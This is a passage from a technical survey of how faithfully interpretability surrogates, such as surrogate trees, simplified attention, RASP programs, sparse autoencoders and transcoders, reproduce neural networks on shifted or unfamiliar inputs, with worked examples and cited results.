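An analyst who has records from the new population can use them to fit the surrogate instead of guessing at possible shifts. In *ShapShift*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) do this with surrogate trees to explain why a network's average prediction has changed.

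A tree that returns a constant in each leaf can go wrong on average in only one way. Suppose the leaf for incomes above 60,000 returns 0.7, because the network's scores there averaged 0.7 under $P$. If the new applicants in that leaf earn far more, the network's average may rise to 0.85, but the tree still returns 0.7. Adding up these changes over all leaves gives the average gap between network and tree under $Q$:

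$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g] = \sum_{\text{leaves } L} Q(L)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[f \mid L] - \mathbb{E}_P[f \mid L]\big)$$

Bewley and colleagues compute how much of the change in the network's average prediction comes from such changes within leaves, and call this share unexplained. When they used individual trees from a random forest to explain a change in the forest's predictions about breast cancer, the unexplained share ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%, depending on the tree. For neural networks, they choose the surrogate tree's splits to keep this share low, and report nearly complete explanations across hundreds of shifts in US census data.

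A tree can match the network's average score closely and still have low fidelity, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the network's scores rise by 0.2 for half the people in a leaf and fall by 0.2 for the other half, the leaf's average doesn't change, but the tree's predictions are now further from the network's scores for both halves.

### How little direct evidence there is

Few studies have directly measured the fidelity of readable surrogates of neural networks on tabular data before and after a shift. The main measurements cover the three pairs of places in Lakkaraju and colleagues' study and the two ends of the income range in Eshbaugh's. Recent work on shifts mostly doesn't measure this. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) tests how well additive models with pairwise terms generalise to unfamiliar data, but as predictors of true outcomes. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust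 against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found that the fidelity of heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that matter to a network, fell from 0.778 to 0.584 on wildlife photographs from new camera sites. These figures are not comparable with a surrogate's fidelity because a heat map doesn't predict the network's output.

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied models retrained after the data had changed. Old explanations were consistently less faithful to the retrained model than new ones, though the difference did not grow over time. Because the model has changed as well as the inputs, even a surrogate that matched the old model everywhere would need to be checked against the new one.

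Standards for surrogates have become stricter in other respects. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that reproduce networks built to make predictions from many different tables. It counts a surrogate as faithful only if its predicted probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy is within 3 points of the network's, its labels agree with the network's well beyond chance, and it continues to track the network when researchers intervene on the network's internal parts. The study checks agreement on held-out records, but these come from the same 49 datasets as the records used for fitting, so a surrogate could meet all four conditions and still lose as much fidelity in a new place as MUSE did.

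## Simplified transformers tested on longer, deeper and unfamiliar sequences

Records from two states differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference made a surrogate diverge from its network. With artificial sequences, researchers can change one property and hold the rest fixed, for example by training a network on brackets nested up to ten deep and testing it at depth eleven. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified parts of each network and measured how often the simplified model's predictions matched the original's. This is early work, and the models are much smaller than current language models.

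### Attention and three ways to simplify it

A transformer represents each position in a sequence by a vector, and its attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$. It also computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The query and key determine a score, and the scores determine how much weight each value gets in the head's output $o_i$:

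$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \leq i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \leq i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The middle formula, the softmax, turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If three positions have scores of 5, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 98.7% and the others about 0.7% each.

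Friedman and colleagues simplified attention in three ways. The first is a projection. They ran the network on training data, collected the keys and queries, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these are largest on average. They then replaced each key $k$ with $\Pi k$, where $\Pi$ is the projection onto the first $r$ of these directions (the leading singular vectors). With two or three directions, a person can plot the keys and look for patterns.

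Clustering sorts the vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group, which a person might label "opening bracket at depth 3". One-hot attention puts all of a head's weight on the highest-scoring position. It needs no data, while projection and clustering depend on the sequences the researcher collected the vectors from.

In each case the result is a replacement model, like those built from transcoders, but with a much simpler substitute part.

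### Brackets nested deeper than in training

In a correctly nested sequence such as `( [ ] { } )`, each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket still open. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with 20 types of bracket and a depth of at most 10. To predict the right closing bracket, the network has to find the matching opening bracket, even if many other pairs have opened and closed in between.

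The tests of the simplified models used three kinds of new sequence. The first kind had the same structure, or pattern of opening and closing brackets, as a training sequence but different bracket types. The second had a structure that did not occur in training, and the third was nested more than 10 levels deep. Sequences of the first kind are new only in a weak sense. Ten pairs of brackets can form only 16,796 structures, but bracket types can be assigned to each structure in $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, ways. A held-out set of short sequences may therefore share almost no sequences with the training set and still test few new structures.

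With four dimensions, the projected model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for seen structures, but on fewer for unseen structures, which the original handled well. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. Someone who studied the projected model would conclude that the network had learned a rule that stops working just past its training depth, and so underestimate how well the network generalises.

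### Directions that hardly vary in the data

Friedman and colleagues explain such failures by pointing out that a feature with little variance in the data can still matter elsewhere. A constructed network shows how. Suppose its keys have many coordinates but use only two of them to record the depth $t$ of a bracket:

$$k = \big(\min(t, 10),\; \max(0, t - 10),\; 0, \dots, 0\big)$$

Up to depth 10, the second coordinate of every key is zero, so one dimension reproduces the keys exactly and the projected model matches the network on all training sequences. At depth 12 the key is $(10, 2, 0, \dots)$, and projection turns it into $(10, 0, 0, \dots)$, the key for depth 10. The surrogate cannot tell brackets at depths 10, 11 and 12 apart. Clustering fails in the same way, because the centre nearest to the depth-12 key is the one for depth 10.

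Keeping more dimensions would not reliably help. Once the first direction accounts for all the training keys, the data provide no basis for choosing the second coordinate over any of the unused ones. The two correlated features were underdetermined in the same way, but here the problem is inside the network.

The formula for the lost part of a score makes the general problem clear. If the researcher projects both the query and the key onto the same directions, the score changes by

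$$\frac{q^\top k - (\Pi q)^\top (\Pi k)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q^\top (I - \Pi)\, k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Singular value decomposition makes the discarded part, $(I - \Pi)k$, as small as possible on average over the data used to compute it. On a shifted distribution the discarded part can be any size.

A small discarded part can also matter, because its effect depends on the query. Suppose the researcher simplifies only the keys, which vary by ±5 in one direction and ±0.25 in another. The second direction accounts for about 0.25% of their variance, so it looks like noise. But if the query has a component of 10 in that direction (after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$), two keys that differ only there have scores 5 apart, and one gets 148 times the weight of the other. The projected model gives them equal weight. If the first direction always decides between candidates in the training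 data, this error has little effect on fidelity until the model gets an input where two candidates tie in that direction.

A researcher can test whether the data or the limit on dimensions caused a failure by recomputing the singular vectors on deeper sequences, keeping the same number of them, and measuring agreement on other deep sequences. If agreement recovers from 60% to 95%, for example, the original choice of data caused most of the loss. The remaining 5% may come from having too few dimensions, or from choosing them by variance instead of by their effect on predictions.

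### Attention sharper than the network's own

One-hot attention erred in the other direction. It did slightly better than the original network on more deeply nested brackets, so a person who relied on it would overestimate how well the network generalises. Because the method uses no data, this error comes from the simplification itself.

Softmax attention gives every position some weight, and the total given to wrong positions can grow with the length of the input. If the right position's score exceeds each of $n$ others by $\Delta$, its weight is

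$$a = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the right position's attention score is 5 higher than each of the others, it gets 88% of the weight among 20 others, 50% among 150 and 23% among 500. One-hot attention always gives it 100%. The original and the one-hot version therefore behave almost identically on short inputs, but on long ones the original may answer wrongly while the one-hot version is still right. This may have happened with the deeper brackets.

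The effect can be much larger than Friedman and colleagues found. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained networks to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. One kind of network, which used a soft count of the candidates, was right on only 42% of sets with 4,096 items. He then kept the same trained weights but used only the highest-scoring candidates and the number of ties among them, which is close to one-hot attention. This version was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size. The two versions can therefore agree on at most about 42% of the largest sets.

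In another of Mohsenvand's tests, based on the card game SET, a network had to decide whether any two cards on a table completed a set with a third card. Six networks trained with 8 cards on the table averaged 72.0% accuracy when tested with 364. Multiplying their attention scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised this to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and keeping only the top scores gave 99.8%. This is an improvement for Mohsenvand, who wants networks that work on large inputs, but each step makes the surrogate less like the original networks, which is a problem for anyone using it to describe them.

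Sharper attention does not remove every failure on large inputs. Mohsenvand also found networks whose learned scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. Errors this small hardly matter among 16 items, but among thousands they can put the wrong item first, and even one-hot attention then picks it.

Changing the network could also narrow the gap. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proposes adjusting the softmax based on how spread out the weights are, to sharpen attention that would otherwise be diffuse. A network with this change should differ less from its one-hot version on long inputs.

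### Flattening attention

One-hot attention suits heads that look up a single position, but a head that counts brackets needs to average over many. The opposite simplification gives every earlier position equal weight. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) applied it to all the heads of small transformers that classified bracket sequences as valid or invalid.

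They trained 270 of these networks on data consistent with either of two rules. One rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither. The unfamiliar test sequences, such as `())(`, had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so a network's answers on them showed which rule it followed.

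Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a small effect on familiar sequences was a poor guide to the effect on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues scored the unfamiliar sequences by the nesting rule. Flattening lowered that score for networks with one type of attention head and raised it for networks with another, so a flattened surrogate could make a network look either worse or better at nesting than it was.

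A few of the networks followed neither rule on unfamiliar sequences, instead accepting every sequence that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. They cannot have relied on this shortcut for familiar sequences, because they were at least 99% accurate on those and the shortcut is wrong on half of the invalid ones. A surrogate that counts brackets would match such a network almost perfectly on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the surrogate would accept every sequence, while the network would reject those that begin with a closing bracket. Such sequences make up 55% of all 20-bracket sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, so fidelity would fall to 45%.

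Li and colleagues also found that familiar data can help predict whether a network will follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar sequences. Some heads distributed their attention according to where the closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the rule on unfamiliar sequences, even when the heads worked against it there. The researchers found this by comparing hundreds of networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar data they could check, which an analyst with a single network cannot do. In addition, a quarter of the heads of one type attended to the opposite set of positions on unfamiliar sequences from the one their behaviour on familiar data implied.

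### From Java to other programming languages

In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained models to continue real Java programs, then compared the original and simplified versions on Java and three other languages (JavaScript, PHP and Go).

The largest gap was on words that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement with the original model on these words to 75% on Java, and to as little as 61% on other languages. Even in the worst case, most of the disagreement was present before the shift, since the simplification caused 25 percentage points of disagreement on Java and the change of language added 14.

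Predicting repeated words depends heavily on attention because a network can copy them from earlier in the text. If a program contains `cart.total` and later `cart.`, an attention head can match the current context with the earlier one and copy what followed. A projection computed on Java keeps the directions that distinguish contexts common in Java. PHP variable names start with a dollar sign, which is rare in Java, so the distinctions that matter in PHP may lie in directions that the projection discards.

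Deeper nesting in Java, by contrast, produced no clear gap between the original and simplified models. Java has only a few types of bracket, and the indentation and surrounding words often make the next bracket easy to predict, so the models may have had less need to track depth.

### Whole networks rewritten as programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, replaced entire small transformers with short programs in a language designed to mirror attention. They translated each network into a program, then removed or simplified whatever had little effect on its predictions. For a network that finds the most common character in a string, this reduced the program from 16 million lines to three.

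The extracted program for brackets of one type nested up to four deep has four lines. It averages over all earlier positions to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket while fewer than four are open, a closing bracket while at least one is open, and the end of the sequence when none are open.

The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens but fitted the programs on inputs of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the network on every scored prediction for at least 90% of inputs. In their main comparison of algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, the method succeeded on all the networks that stayed accurate on long inputs and on none of the others.

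They then took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor beyond 100. The method had found no acceptable program for any of them when the fitting data included long inputs. When fitted on short inputs only, it found acceptable, readable programs for three of the six. These programs did not match the networks on longer inputs, so the programs could not explain why the networks failed there. Layer normalisation, which the method replaces with a fixed linear step, became important on long inputs.

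A program that passes the 90% test can still be much less faithful on the longest inputs. For most tasks, input lengths were spread evenly up to 150, so if all the mismatches fell above length 100, a program that just passed would fail to match the network on 30% of those inputs. Reporting the match rate separately for each range of lengths would show whether this happens.

Whether a network generalises to long inputs also doesn't fully determine whether a program can imitate it. The researchers retrained networks with different random seeds. For a harder counting task, they extracted programs from two of ten networks, although none of the ten generalised well to long inputs. For one copying task, all ten generalised, but the method worked on only seven.

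### Larger language models

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) simplified attention in much larger models, including TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights and a version of Llama with about 3 billion. They gave a language model examples of each head's attention pattern and asked it to write a short Python program that predicts the pattern from the text. They then replaced the heads with these programs, starting with the programs that fitted best.

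The examples came from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. On such stories, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Hayes and colleagues tested the programs on different text using six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. They report that replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy.

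This is weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems, because many of the replaced heads hardly affected the answers. Deleting the same heads gave almost the same accuracy as replacing them with programs, until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Up to those points, accuracy cannot show that the programs describe the heads correctly.

Hayes and colleagues also measured accuracy, not fidelity, on these questions. Counting how often the edited and original models give the same answer would measure fidelity directly and require no more model runs than counting correct answers.

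## Replacement components for language models on text unlike their training data

Hayes and colleagues fitted their attention programs to simple stories, and other replacement components for language models are also fitted to a chosen body of text. To build a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, researchers run a language model on a collection of text, often billions of tokens, record its internal activations and fit the new component to them. The collection determines the fitting distribution $P$. A component fitted to web pages may reproduce the network's activations well on other web pages but badly on a conversation or on a request with scrambled spelling.

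### Training on activations

The vector that a transformer keeps for each position may hold several thousand numbers, and every layer reads it and then adds to it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, known as a dictionary. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use this form:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

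The encoder computes a score for each of 65,536 features, keeps the 100 highest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds up the results. Training minimises the average squared error between the encoder's input $x$ and the decoder's output $\hat{x}$, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. A person can then read the passages that activate a feature and label it, for example as "Python programming".

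Rare concepts contribute little to this average, as rare applicants did to the loan surrogate's score. Because the dictionary has limited room, training tends to omit these concepts or merge them with others.

A transcoder has the same two parts, but its target is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of the MLP there, then

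$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The loss has two parts:

$$\sum_{\ell} \big\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

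The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalises active features. The vector $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell$ concatenates everything that feature $i$ writes to different layers. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features. The constant $c$ controls how soon tanh levels off, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours sparsity over accuracy.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model on the kind of general text used to train the model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model, they added data from its fine-tuning. The largest transcoders had normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

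### Error terms and exactness on one prompt

Even on familiar text, a full replacement model produces internal activations unlike those in the transcoder's training data. Researchers train the transcoder on the source network's activations, but later layers of the replacement model receive inputs that contain errors from earlier layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these errors can compound. If each layer amplified an error by 20%, the error would be about 18 times as large after 16 layers.

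To study a single prompt $p$, they therefore build a local replacement model. They keep the attention patterns that the source network produced on $p$, along with the scaling factors of its normalisation layers, and add an error term at each layer:

$$\varepsilon^\ell(p) = y^\ell(p) - \hat{y}^\ell(p)$$

The transcoder's output plus this remainder equals the MLP's output, so the local model matches the source network exactly on $p$. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes the same kind of remainder in circuits built from autoencoders.

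The match is exact by construction, whichever transcoder is used. If a transcoder always returned zero, the error terms would contain every MLP's entire output, and the local model would still be exact. The loan analyst could similarly store the difference between her surrogate and the network for one applicant and add it back whenever she scores that applicant, but this would not improve the surrogate's predictions for anyone else. Error terms computed on one prompt are also wrong for another, so an exact match on the first prompt is no evidence that the model is faithful on the second.

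Ameisen and colleagues tested how far the match extends by making the same small changes to the internal activations of both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). But their normalised squared difference was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

The size of the error terms is more informative than the exact match. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a user's request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program that searches for passwords. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because, on the scrambled words, almost everything in their diagram of the computation was an error term. They suggest that the transcoder reconstructed the activations poorly because the prompt was so unlike typical text.

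### Web text and chat text

Refusals also provide a more direct test of how much the training text matters. In an earlier experiment that Galichin and colleagues cite, researchers trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 features and saw 400 million tokens, but one learned from the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other from real conversations with chatbots. Both explained more of the variance in the model's activations on the kind of text they were trained on:

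| Variance explained | On chat text | On web text |
|---|---|---|
| **Autoencoder trained on chat text** | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| **Autoencoder trained on web text** | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The next test measured how well each autoencoder preserved the refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. Both sets of activations were passed through each autoencoder, and the difference was recomputed. The autoencoder trained on chat text came closer to the original direction in both angle and length. One of its features approximated the direction better than a combination of 32 features from the autoencoder trained on web text. A likely reason is that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a feature for them would hardly reduce the average loss.

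The autoencoder's training text affected how well it reconstructed the refusal direction more than the version of the model did. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. But the experiment covered only one small model family, with one autoencoder for each combination of text and model.

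Other results suggest that autoencoders are more portable. For Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself, judged by how well the model still predicted text. This comparison excluded unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and which the autoencoders reconstructed very badly. The autoencoders for the first version of Gemma 2B did not transfer, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's weights more than usual.

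Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model. They trained autoencoders on web text with the base versions of six models, at three depths in each. Switching to chat text raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and also switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen2.5 models lost little from either change. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data, which would make chat text less of a shift.

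Autoencoders transfer between models more easily than transcoders. An autoencoder has to reconstruct its input, so a new model changes only the inputs it receives. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output, so if fine-tuning changes the MLP's weights, the correct output for a given input changes too.

An autoencoder can transfer well on average and still reconstruct the refusal direction poorly, because a direction with little variance hardly affects the average. An analyst interested in refusals would therefore learn little from the average score. Galichin and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 2B. They chose the 64 features of a base-model autoencoder that responded most strongly to harmful instructions in the chat model, and combined them to fit the refusal direction as closely as possible. The result had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, leaving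 about 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

Text such as a legal contract in verse can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar concepts in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether autoencoders can still identify the concepts in such cases. An autoencoder can fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions, or because its encoder picks the wrong features from a good dictionary.

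A small example shows how the encoder can fail on its own. Suppose a model represents three concepts as arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and adds up the arrows of the active concepts in proportion to their strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. The training text contains concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. The encoder's feature for concept 1 applies a fixed weighting to the two coordinates, followed by a ReLU. To ignore concept 2, it has to compute

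$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_3)$$

because the three arrows add up to zero. This is correct on all the training text, where $z_1$ and $z_3$ are never both positive. If concepts 1 and 3 then appear together at full strength, the feature returns 0 and misses concept 1 entirely.

The correct dictionary still contains enough information to find both concepts, since only arrows 1 and 3 can produce that activation if at most two concepts are active. An algorithm can find them by solving a new problem for each activation $y$:

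$$\min_h \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Wh\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $W$ is the dictionary, and the second term favours solutions with few active features. Solving this problem is slower than running an encoder once, but the solution does not depend on which concepts occurred together in the encoder's training data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used this method to separate the two kinds of error. They generated artificial activations from 50 to 10,000 concepts, withheld certain combinations from training, and tested whether the recovered features could be used to tell if a particular concept was strongly active. Solving for each activation with the true dictionary gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. Solving with an autoencoder's learned dictionary was barely more accurate than using the autoencoder's own encoder, because many of the learned directions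 were substantially wrong and a better way of choosing among them could not help much.

More data did not solve the problem for autoencoders, but it helped an older method that alternates between solving for the active concepts and updating the dictionary. With 100 concepts, that method's recovery score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 (out of 1) by 1,000 training examples. With thousands of concepts, it also learned a poor dictionary, and its score fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts. It did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that the number of concepts caused the failure, not the shift.

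These experiments measure how well a method recovers concepts planted in the data, not how often a replacement model agrees with a language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested activations from real language models. On Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for an autoencoder, but the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so the direct evidence for the failure on new combinations comes only from artificial data.

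### A transcoder that memorises

Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder with zero error on the training text could still have learned a different function from the MLP's. Olah (2025) shows how this can happen with a very simple function in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he describes as very preliminary.

The source network takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two ReLUs per coordinate do this exactly:

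$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on such data, a transcoder finds almost exactly these ReLUs. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of a single point $p$, which has 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

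$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

This feature responds to $p$ and returns $p$, which is the correct output. The features for the first three coordinates also became inactive on $p$, so the transcoder needed one active feature for this point instead of three, which lowered its sparsity penalty. The source network does not treat $p$ differently from any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not. Such features appeared when training combined enough repetition with enough pressure towards sparsity.

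An exaggerated version shows the effect on other inputs. Suppose the memorising feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and adds the result to all three outputs. The feature for the first coordinate computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3)$, and the features for the other two coordinates follow the same pattern.

| First three coordinates | Source network | Transcoder |
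|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ |
| $(0.8, 0.8, 0.8)$ | $(0.8, 0.8, 0.8)$ | $(0.4, 0.4, 0.4)$ |

At the repeated point, the outputs agree but respond differently to small changes. Raising $x_1$ slightly raises only the first output of the source network, but it raises all three outputs of the transcoder. The Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input, therefore reveals the difference without any inputs far from the data. Olah proposes adding a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

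$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Computing both tables in full would take an enormous amount of computation for a real model, so he compares how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

Jacobian matching can fail because a transcoder can match the Jacobian using features that are barely active but have large weights. These features affect the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian contains traces of those other concepts, which a readable replacement should leave out.

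*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Features that closely resembled individual neurons accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining features on their own reached only about 0.05. The score shows that this transcoder responds quite differently from the MLP to small changes in its input, but given Olah's doubts about perfect matching, it cannot be converted into an expected loss of fidelity.

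### Two steps turned into one

Cross-layer transcoders can also fail because a feature in an early layer can directly supply the output of a later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a small network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1, and computes whether both $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$.

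It works in two steps. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs within each pair:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

One neuron in the second layer combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If both pairs differ, the first layer's outputs add up to 2 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

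The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four input patterns that give the answer "yes", and wrote the final answer from that layer. The original network cannot give the answer if its second-layer neuron is removed, but someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the second layer computes nothing of its own. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two steps.

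The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The concatenated vector has length 2, so with $c$ and the activation both equal to 1, the penalty is $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of $4\tanh(1) \approx 3.05$. Once an early feature is active, having it also write to later layers adds very little to the penalty.

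Nobody knows the correct circuit in a real language model, so the evidence is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small trained on web text, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way did not have this imbalance.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and correctly predicts "sell" after a list of verbs. Per-layer transcoders suggested that general features for lists of present-tense verbs contribute to this prediction. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features and suggested pure memorisation. The general features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and inactive on all 20 control prompts. This makes the per-layer explanation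 more plausible, but the model may still rely on memorisation for the licence itself.

### Does a wrong mechanism matter?

In an online discussion of this work, a reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the toy network give clearly different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. He thought an incorrect circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

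Lange, one of the researchers, liked the idea of such a test but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness. Two programs could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would agree on every new input, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other. When another reader suggested that a one-layer transcoder could be faithful to the toy network, Lange replied that it could not, because the network uses two steps. He gave no example of an input on which their outputs differ.

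Whether such an input exists depends on the exact lookup table. Consider two tables, A and B, that both give the right answer on all 16 original inputs. Table A adds up four features of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3)$, one for each choice of signs. Table B uses $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d)) - 1\big)$ instead.

| Input $(a, b, c, d)$ | Network | Table A | Table B |
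|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.75, -0.75, 0.75, -0.75)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(2, -1, 1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both tables match the network on the 16 original inputs. Table A also matches it whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, although it skips a step. This supports Lange's point that a surrogate can give the right outputs through the wrong mechanism, at least within a certain range. Table B gives wrong outputs inside that range and Table A gives them outside it, so the reader's test is worth running on any particular transcoder.

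The reader's standard is right for someone who only needs to predict the network's outputs. But people also use replacement models to predict the effects of altering the network. For that purpose, the mechanism matters even if the outputs agree on every input. Both tables wrongly imply that removing the second-layer neuron would change nothing.

The researchers suggested applying the penalty separately to each layer a feature writes to, but they had not tested this. Another participant in the discussion had tried a version of it on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

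### Replacing every MLP at once

Tests of complete replacement models show how much these errors affect a language model's predictions, but most tests so far have used one kind of text at a time. Ameisen and colleagues measured their 50% match rate on prompts from the Pile, excluding its books.

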